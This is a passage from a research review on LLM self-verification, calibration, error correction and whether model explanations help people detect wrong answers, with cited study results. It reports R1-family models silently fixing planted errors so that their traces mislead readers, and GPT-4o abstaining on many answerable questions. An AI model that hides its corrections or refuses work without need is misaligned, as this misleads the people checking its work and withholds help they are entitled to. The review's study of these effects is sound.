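| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On the science questions, verification helped three of the models a great deal. If an operator kept only the half of Qwen-7B's answers with the highest verification confidence, 12.1% of the kept answers would be wrong, compared with 36.2% using LL-AVG. On TruthfulQA, the same step would lower the error rate only from 39.2% to 35.1%, while LL-SUM would lower it to 25.7% without a second call to the model. TinyLlama's verification tended to give wrong TruthfulQA answers more confidence than right ones.

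The gains on ARC may partly reflect a weak starting point. LL-AVG ranked answers barely better than chance, and its top-ranked option was not necessarily the answer the model would have written if asked. In those cases, the true/false question may have been more of a first proper attempt at the problem than a review of an earlier answer.

In some cases, verification improved ranking but worsened calibration. It raised Qwen-7B's expected calibration error from 0.166 to 0.239 on ARC and from 0.123 to 0.351 on TruthfulQA. The resulting confidence score can help an operator decide which answers to withhold, but it would mislead a user who read it as a probability.

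### Why shared misconceptions survive a check

When a model checks its own explanation, it can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake again. If it misread "pounds" as "kilograms", rereading the question may expose the error. But if it learned from its training data that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, it will probably rely on the same false claim when it checks its answer.

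Bayes' rule shows what such a check is worth:

odds of being right after approval = odds before × (share of right answers approved / share of wrong answers approved)

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the model then checks them itself. If the check approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the approved answers are right. If the errors are misconceptions and the check approves 90% of those too, only 60% of the approved answers are right, the same as before the check, so approval gives the user no more reason to believe an answer.

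This could explain why verification did worse on TruthfulQA, but Phalod presents it as an interpretation, since the two sets of questions differ in many other ways. The LL-SUM results also complicate this explanation, because Qwen-7B's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA better than its true/false verdicts did. The model may therefore have had some information about its errors that asking for a verdict didn't reveal. The comparison isn't exact, because LL-SUM can choose different answers from the ones the model verified.

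### Planting the same error in two places

When a model misses its own mistake, it may lack the knowledge to see it or fail to apply knowledge it has. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these possibilities by placing a flawed answer, such as "1 + 1 is 3", at the start of the model's own reply and letting the model continue. Tsui then put the same text in the user's message and let the model respond. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it must have had the knowledge.

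The share of this ability that goes missing is what Tsui calls the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with error in own text / accuracy with error in user's text)

Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table shows how often models reached the right answer.

| Planted error | In the model's own text | In the user's text | In the model's own text, followed by "Wait" |
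|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics, errors from real model solutions | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The effect also appeared in Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, which corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors when they were in the user's message and 42.7% when they were in its own reply.

Some of this gap may have little to do with self-criticism. A reply that contains a complete answer is a natural place to stop, whereas a user who supplies an answer with a question seems to be inviting a check. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

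He did find evidence that the difference in role matters inside the model. He measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two conditions, then shifted it towards the condition in which the user had made the error. With this shift, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 25.8% of its own planted errors on school mathematics, up from 1.9%. A random shift of the same size had no effect.

The result for real mistakes is much less encouraging. Small open models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own errors when Tsui presented those errors as the user's text. The models evidently knew enough to catch the errors they corrected, but they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A small model would therefore probably correct few of its mistakes if its explanation were pasted into a new chat as someone else's work.

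Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, but every question in the benchmark contains an error. A model could therefore score well by rejecting everything it had written, so a higher score doesn't show that it would leave a correct explanation alone. Yang and colleagues' error-seeking prompt lowered accuracy, which is a reason to measure the break rate before using "Wait" as a general remedy.

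### Labelling text as the model's own

Telling a model who wrote a text can change how it judges the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) told model judges that the work they were scoring was their own or someone else's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on each of four criteria, while the real source had no significant effect. This resembles choice-supportive bias, which disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model.

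Without labels, the evidence that models favour their own writing is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down.

Telling a model that its explanation came from someone else may make it score the explanation lower. But if scores fall equally for right and wrong explanations, the model is no better at telling them apart.

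### What reasoning models have changed

Models trained to reason have become much better at correcting planted errors since the 2023 paper. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. When an error was planted in its own text, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 84.3% with it on.

Tsui attributes the difference largely to training data. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training examples. The typical example contained none in most ordinary datasets, 30 in one collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76.0%.

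That figure overstates the improvement, because the blind spot also shrinks when a model gets worse at correcting the user's errors. On school mathematics, training raised Llama's accuracy at correcting its own planted errors from 1.9% to 36.3%, but lowered its accuracy at correcting the user's errors from 65.2% to 55.6%.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without reasoning training could recover from errors planted in their reasoning, sometimes without acknowledging the errors.

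Such silent corrections can mislead people who read the explanation. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in reasoning traces for school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family left the error uncorrected in the trace but still gave the right final answer. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B did so more often, in 42.7% of cases on these problems and 81.9% on a harder set. A reader who found the uncorrected error in an R1 model's trace would have good reason to doubt the answer, but the answer would usually be right.

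Whether reasoning helps models recover from their own mistakes depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* counted how many traces with at least one detected failure still ended in the right answer. On tasks that benefit from step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered at two to three times the rate of ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that the study describes as pattern matching, ordinary models recovered more often.

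Current models can benefit from rechecking their work without new evidence, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in *SIRIS*. Recovery from errors is harder to judge when a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer, because the results of its actions can reveal a mistake. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered unaided from 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks.

*SecondChance* (2026) applied a stricter standard to agents, measuring whether they recovered completely as well as whether they corrected the error. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases unaided and 27% with a repair plan. Correcting an error often did not lead to a complete recovery. In one environment, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of its errors with a plan but never recovered completely.

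### Whether models act on their confidence

A model might have a good signal of when it is likely to be wrong and still not use it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence affects a model's decision to answer or abstain. The models replied to four-option factual questions with a single digit and no explanation.

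| Phase | What the researchers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recorded GPT-4o's answers and confidence with no option to abstain | 63.7% right |
| 2 | Offered a fifth option, to abstain | GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions |
| 3 | Altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B | Abstention ranged from 66.5% to 7.0% |
| 4 | Told GPT-4o to abstain below a stated level of confidence | Its confidence and the stated level had similar effects |

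In phase 1, the researchers calculated confidence from the model's probabilities for the answer options, which they adjusted to match accuracy. They recorded this confidence before the model could abstain, so the option to abstain could not have influenced it.

In phase 2, this confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easy it was to find relevant information. Its standardised effect was 0.99, about ten times that of the strongest alternative. Raising confidence by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was 77%.

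However, GPT-4o used its confidence poorly. Between phases 1 and 2, its wrong answers fell by 63%, from 363 to 134, but its right answers fell by 53%, from 637 to 300. Its accuracy on the questions it answered in phase 2 was 69.1%.

The model could have used its confidence to make a much better choice of which questions to answer. On a separate set of questions, its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves with that AUROC, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have given about 94% accuracy.

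The prompt may explain part of the shortfall. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and advice to the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

### What the intervention shows

Phase 3 tested cause and effect. Kumaran and colleagues chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and on the other 25 it preferred its best answer only weakly. The researchers subtracted the average internal activity for the weak-preference questions from the average for the strong-preference questions, then added or removed this difference while Gemma answered 500 new questions.

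Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without intervention. Pushing its activity towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and pushing it towards high confidence lowered the rate to 7.0%. A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to shifts in confidence between the answers and the option to abstain, and another 26.2% to changes in how much confidence Gemma required before answering.

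This is good evidence that the altered activity controls whether Gemma answers. It is weaker evidence that the activity represents Gemma's confidence in being right, because the researchers defined high and low confidence partly by the probability of abstaining. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any answer. The analysis then explained abstention by changes in the gap between the probability of abstaining and that of the most probable answer, so it was almost certain to attribute a large share of abstention to "confidence".

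Making Gemma more cautious also improved its accuracy only a little. When it answered a third of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were right, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93% of them.

In phase 4, GPT-4o followed the instruction only loosely. The stated level at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly:

level = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives about 46%, so GPT-4o would abstain half the time when told to answer if it was more than 46% confident, even though its confidence was 80%. Given the same instruction, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated confidence level reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings, and 13 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the stated level was 100%. Whether a model uses its confidence can therefore depend on how the instruction is worded.

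The models also relied partly on a weaker signal. When Kumaran and colleagues asked the four models how confident they were, each model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than its probabilities did. But stated confidence still helped predict when the models would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities.

### Detecting an error while reasoning

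Abstaining from a one-digit answer takes a single decision, but a model writing an explanation has to detect a mistake partway through and change course. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models without reasoning training, using more than 27,000 altered continuations of their reasoning. The models tended to leave a mistaken line of reasoning when researchers inserted a statement of uncertainty, but failed to produce such a statement at the right moment themselves.

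The study therefore suggests leaving detection to a separate monitor, which would insert the warning where it detects a likely error. This would solve only part of the problem, since the models corrected fewer than 40% of their errors even when the researchers showed them where the errors were.

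## Whether explanations help people notice wrong answers

When a model doesn't correct its own mistake, the person reading its explanation may be the only one who can catch it. The explanation could expose a bad step, or it could make the wrong answer more convincing. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to compare how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones.

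### Persuasion without information

False trust means accepting a wrong answer because of its explanation. Suppose people accept 75% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones when they see no explanations. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. In a test that used only right answers, the explanations would look successful, but they also lead people to accept another 20 of every 100 wrong answers.

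Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate people's ability to tell two things apart from their general willingness to say yes. It measures that ability with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The idea is that right answers seem more convincing to people on average than wrong ones, but the bell curves for the two overlap, and people accept every answer above some cut-off. The distance between the peaks of the curves is d′.

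| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 75% | 60% | 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42 |
| With explanations | 90% | 80% | 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44 |

The explanations lowered the cut-off but hardly changed people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They persuaded without informing.

Counting correct judgements can hide this. If half the answers are right, the explanations lower the share of correct judgements from 57.5% to 55% and look slightly harmful. If 80% are right, the same explanations raise it from 68% to 76% and look clearly helpful, because accepting more answers leads to more correct judgements when most answers are right.

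### The gap between people and models

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered four-choice academic questions, and their confidence was the probability they assigned to the letter they chose. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words, and its confidence was the probability it assigned to its answer being true.

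Each model then wrote an explanation of its answer. The researchers showed the questions and explanations to 122 people, who estimated how likely each answer was to be right without seeing the model's confidence. The researchers had chosen questions across a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 ECE | GPT-3.5 AUROC | PaLM 2 ECE | PaLM 2 AUROC | GPT-4o mini ECE | GPT-4o mini AUROC |
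|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 | 0.154 | 0.746 | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| People's, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 | 0.291 | 0.602 | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| People's, wording matched to model confidence | 0.150 | 0.694 | 0.225 | 0.652 | 0.111 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for the difference in calibration between people and the model, and "discrimination gap" for the difference in discrimination. The calibration gap was large for the two older models, mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy. For GPT-4o mini it was only 0.024. The discrimination gap was large for all three models, and largest for GPT-4o mini. People could therefore be nearly as well calibrated as the model and still have little idea which of its answers were wrong.

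An AUROC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, so these readers were even worse at spotting errors than those in the invented example. Self-reported knowledge of the subject made no significant difference.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 people explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations also came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones a median of 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the level of certainty, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

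People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at judging whether they were correct. The average AUROC was 0.57 for the briefest versions and 0.54 for the long ones, where 0.5 is chance. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the levels of certainty without regard to the model's real confidence, so the wording was often misleading.

To estimate what honest wording would do, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "I am not sure" when its confidence was 65% or lower and "I am sure" when it was above 75%. Matching closed much of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and about a third of it for PaLM 2 (last row of the table).

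These gains are probably somewhat too high. Nobody in the experiment saw a full set of matched explanations, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. However, the average AUROC for GPT-3.5 over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.649, above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations. Gains also appeared in a further experiment with 81 people, which used a different prompt to change the wording.

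The wording led to the improvement only by conveying information the model already had, so it can't help people notice an error when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

Asking a model to write about its doubts can also make a good explanation worse. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together would then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was not sure, it suggested that the carts might move in different directions. The short version of its explanation ended by naming a different option as correct. A system could avoid this by reporting the level of confidence without asking the model to invent reasons for doubt.

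On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They mostly agreed with the model. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Matched wording made people better at recognising doubtful answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. A parent who learns that 33 mL is doubtful benefits only if they then ask a pharmacist or read the label.

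### Certainty cues on right answers

One sentence about certainty can change what people do. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six fact-checking questions each, and showed them a model's answer and reasoning for every question. The reasoning was either sound or flawed, and it ended with an expression of certainty (such as "I am confident in my reasoning"), an expression of uncertainty, or neither.

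People adopted 96% of the answers with a cue expressing certainty, 91% of those with no cue and 84% of those with a cue expressing uncertainty. They adopted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. Showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or only when people clicked a button made no significant difference.

The 96% is probably not evidence of false trust, because the answers seem to have been right even when the reasoning was flawed. In the published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model correctly answers no in both versions. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California, but then places it on the Atlantic and reaches the right conclusion. Sun and colleagues describe changing the reasoning and the cue, and they mention no wrong answers, although they don't explicitly say that every answer was right.

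If every answer was right, the uncertain wording did harm by leading people to reject correct answers. The experiment would then contain no wrong answers, so it can't show whether confident wording makes people more likely to accept wrong answers or whether uncertain wording helps people catch them.

The effect of flawed reasoning is also hard to judge. Someone who reads that Miami is in California has good reason to distrust the explanation, but most people can answer the question without it, and rejecting the answer because of the bad step would be a mistake here. Sun and colleagues also say that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning did, but their study had no condition without reasoning to compare it with.

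The study shows that people respond to certainty cues that carry no information. Each cue appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, but it still changed how many answers people adopted. Matching a model's wording to its certainty can therefore help only if that certainty is informative. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that the hedges it examined were often uninformative, so a chatbot that simply hedged more could make its users reject answers at random.

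### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people were given difficult factual questions with responses from a fictional model called Theta. Each response gave a correct or incorrect answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

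Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations. Sources must therefore have increased d′, a measure of how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, whatever the exact acceptance rates. Explanations may have only made people more willing to accept answers, without helping them tell which were right.

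People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they treated contradictions as a sign that the answer was unreliable. The evidence on contradictions is weaker than the evidence on sources because Kim and colleagues used contradictions that arose naturally in model responses, and those responses may also have differed from the others in other ways.

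A consistent mistake, like the one in the syrup example, would give no such warning. A link to a dosing chart might expose it, but only if the parent opens the link and the chart is the right one. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked source links, and others in which chatbots gave inaccurate or invented sources.

People who saw an explanation or sources also felt more confident in their own answers and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. A fluent explanation can therefore make a user less likely to challenge the answer.

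### Arguments for and against the answer

If an explanation persuades because it argues only one side, one possible fix is to have the model argue both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

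Each of five groups had 25 people. Everyone judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a separately written argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The d′ values below are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

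| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

In Palod and colleagues' results, all four kinds of explanation raised d′, a measure of people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The full trace raised it at least as much as the arguments for and against did, and 60.4% of judgements were correct with either. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved this ability.

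The paper also says that only the two-sided arguments led people to both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summary also did both, by smaller amounts. Only the one-sided argument clearly increased acceptance of wrong answers, and it increased acceptance of right answers by much more.

The two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, while the full trace left it unchanged and raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance would typically produce a difference of about 7 points between two groups. Even the largest difference in d′ (0.16 versus 0.57) could be due to chance. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

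Some arguments against an answer gave no evidence that it was wrong. For example, R1 correctly calculated an integral in one problem. The case against its answer was a list of mistakes someone might make, such as writing −1 instead of 1 in one step, with no claim that R1 had made them. A reader could raise the same objection to any calculation. Two-sided arguments can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if the case against a wrong answer tends to be stronger than the case against a right one.

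Whether people found an explanation helpful was a poor guide to whether they judged the answer correctly. When they said that a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they judged 55.8% of answers correctly, compared with 66.7% when they said it hadn't. They also accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, so "helpful" seems to have meant mainly that the trace was convincing. For two-sided arguments, people did better when they found the arguments helpful, judging 64.0% of answers correctly, compared with 50.9% when they didn't.

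### Confidence that rises without accuracy

Comparing groups doesn't show how a person's judgement changes while reading. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students solve visual puzzles in stages. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. The students first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer and could revise their own. Finally, they saw an explanation and could revise again.

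| Stage | Students' answers right | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Hong and Roth found much the same when people predicted GPT-4's answers, and here too some of the added confidence may have come from answering repeatedly. A comparison group that answered a third time without an explanation would have shown how much.

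In half the puzzles, the explanations were text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the other half, they were heatmaps marking the parts of the image that most influenced a different model. The averages combine both types, so they don't show the effect of written explanations alone.

A larger experiment by Cohen and colleagues compared separate groups of 20 on similar puzzles, with an AI that was right on six of every ten. People who saw a written explanation agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers and found the right answer in 16.2% of the cases where the AI was wrong. For people who saw the AI's probability for each option, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. The difference in cases where the AI was wrong is large, but it narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two groups saw different puzzles and answers from different models.

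Applying a simple rule to the probabilities would have given the right answer 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. The rule was to accept the AI's answer if the probabilities of its top two options differed by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise to keep the person's answer.

### The same pattern in model judges

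*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a forecasting program's predictions of weekly household electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and also served as the readers. The results are therefore not evidence about people, but the study included a control that the human studies lacked.

The control was a placebo explanation, written for a different week's forecast. The judges had to say how large the forecast's error was. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. They were right about equally often in all three conditions. Most of the small rise in confidence may therefore have come from having an explanation, whatever it said, although the placebo's effect was just short of statistical significance.

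In another task, the researchers corrupted the program's inputs by making earlier winter weeks look too low and summer weeks too high. The explanations described the corrupted data as if it made sense. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one.

Lukassen and colleagues treat this as a loss in the ability to detect unreliable forecasts. But with explanations, the judges also accepted more of the reliable forecasts (98.3%, up from 95.0%), and d′, which measures how well they could tell the two kinds apart, was about 1.1 in both conditions. The explanations had made the judges more willing to accept any forecast. That is still dangerous when accepting a bad forecast could have serious consequences, but a stricter cut-off could correct it. A stricter cut-off would not help judges who had lost the ability to tell the forecasts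 apart.

The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. On some tasks, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a useful benefit.

### Explanations that did help

The clearest evidence in favour of explanations comes from the third experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They split 80 people into four groups of 20 and gave them logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose questions so that six of every ten answers were right.

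| What people saw with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people keep its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Persuasion alone would have led people to keep more of the right answers but correct fewer of the wrong ones. The group that saw these explanations was also the only one to score above the AI's own 60%, so people must have contributed something of their own.

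These figures can't be used to calculate d′ because the third column counts only people who found the right answer. Someone who rejected the AI's answer and chose another wrong option would count as a failure, even though they had noticed the error.

Much of the benefit may come from the prompt, which included instructions for ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option and say how each one related to the argument. Even when the model chooses a wrong option, it must also discuss the right one, so a reader can compare the two. An ordinary explanation gives reasons only for the chosen answer. Yoon and colleagues saw a similar benefit when models' own reasoning included alternatives.

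Even with the explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The stated probabilities did not help overall, and Cohen and colleagues note that ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers very high probabilities.

### Task and ability to check

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations work better for verbal problems. Readers can check an explanation of a logical argument against the passage, but for a grid of shapes they have to translate each sentence into a picture. The explanations for the puzzles were probably worse too, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble counting the shapes and the researchers sometimes had to give it the numbers. The experiments also used different models and prompts, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

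Whether readers can check an explanation seems to matter within a task as well. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, but people who had never heard the fact behind a trivia question could judge an explanation by little except how it sounded. That could explain why participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues learned so little from an extra hundred words.

Palod and colleagues asked people before each problem whether they could solve it. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

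| Could they solve it? | Answer only | Arguments for and against | Full reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 56.7% | 58.9% |

People who couldn't readily solve the problem made better judgements when they saw explanations, while people who said they knew the answer made worse ones. Informed readers might abandon a right answer after reading an argument against it. But few people said they knew the answer, so the result in the first row is especially uncertain. The people in the middle row, who could partly check the reasoning, gained the most from two-sided arguments, as one would expect if explanations help by giving readers something to check.

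### What a mistake costs

None of these readers had much to lose. Steyvers and colleagues paid participants a flat amount, Palod and colleagues offered a bonus of up to two dollars, and Cohen and colleagues paid 10 shekels for each right answer. A parent about to give a child medicine might read more carefully, or stop reading and call a pharmacist. These experiments can't show how much better people would do with more at stake.

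The best kind of explanation also depends on the stakes. Suppose the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues found for the full trace and the two-sided arguments hold for 100 answers from another model.

| | Model right on 50: wrong accepted | Model right on 50: right rejected | Model right on 90: wrong accepted | Model right on 90: right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning trace | 27.0 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 22.5 |
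| Arguments for and against | 23.5 | 16.2 | 4.7 | 29.1 |

If the model is right half the time, the two-sided arguments prevent about 3.5 wrong acceptances and cause about 3.7 wrong rejections, so they are worth using if accepting a wrong answer is even slightly worse than rejecting a right one. If the model is right 90% of the time, they prevent only 0.7 wrong acceptances and cause 6.6 wrong rejections, so they are worth using only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about nine times as bad. That is rarely true for a trivia question, but it could easily be true for a dose of medicine, since a parent who rejects a right dose may only have to make a phone call.

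## Scoring an explanation by whether it exposes errors

Experiments with people are slow, so a developer can't run one for every new model. Zhu and colleagues propose a score that AI raters can calculate instead. It measures error verifiability, or how well an explanation lets a reader tell whether the answer is correct. This differs from faithfulness, because an explanation can expose a mistake whether or not it describes how the model got its answer.

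### The balanced score

A rater sees a question with the model's answer and judges whether the answer is correct, then sees the explanation and judges again. Zhu and colleagues sort the cases into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the first judgement was right. They calculate how often the second judgement is right in each group and average the four rates to get the balanced score.

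Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. The table compares three invented raters who make the same first judgements but respond differently to the explanations.

| Model's answer | First judgement | Number of answers | Accepts everything | Keeps first judgement | Learns from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
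| Right | Rejected | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Right | Accepted | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Balanced score | | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Judgements right overall | | | 90% | 74% | 85% |

The rater who accepts every answer has the best overall accuracy but catches none of the ten wrong answers, and the balanced score reflects this. The rater who learns from the explanations makes more mistakes overall but catches six of the ten.

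A rater who ignores the explanations will score 0.5 on average. Suppose that, in the second judgement, such a rater accepts a share *a* of the answers that looked right at first. The rater is then correct on a share *a* of the right answers in that set and 1 − *a* of the wrong ones, and these two shares average 0.5. The same is true of the answers that looked wrong at first. To score above 0.5, a rater has to tell right answers from wrong ones that had seemed equally good.

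### Checking the AI raters against students

Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models as raters: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To test whether the models could replace human raters, they had 19 university students judge 40 answers to competition-style mathematics problems from MATH500, a set of 500. Ten answers came from each of the four groups, so half were wrong.

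All the students had passed a screening test on finding errors in a model's solutions. Each student judged eight answers with explanations and eight without. They spent about three minutes on each answer and had no paper or calculator. No student saw the same problem twice.

| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Students' accuracy | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| AI raters' accuracy, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
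| AI raters' accuracy, after reasoning | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| Agreement with students (κ), immediate verdict | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Agreement with students (κ), after reasoning | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The students did slightly worse with explanations than without them. Each condition had fewer than 150 judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but these results give no evidence that the explanations helped.

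Cohen's κ measures how far two sets of judgements agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both sides accept about half the answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a κ of 0.50 means they agree about 75% of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this level of agreement validates the use of AI raters.

Error verifiability depends on which explanations mislead a reader, and the 75% agreement between students and AI raters is weak evidence that the same explanations mislead both. With explanations, the students were right 80.9% of the time and the AI raters 84.8%. Because both were usually right, they would have agreed on about 72% of the judgements even if their mistakes had been unrelated.

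### How long the rater thinks

In one version of the procedure, the AI raters can write up to 256 tokens of reasoning before they judge an answer without its explanation, but must say yes or no immediately when they see the explanation. On the 40 answers, this makes the explanations look useless, since accuracy is 85.0% without them and 84.8% with them. If the raters reason both times, the explanations raise accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

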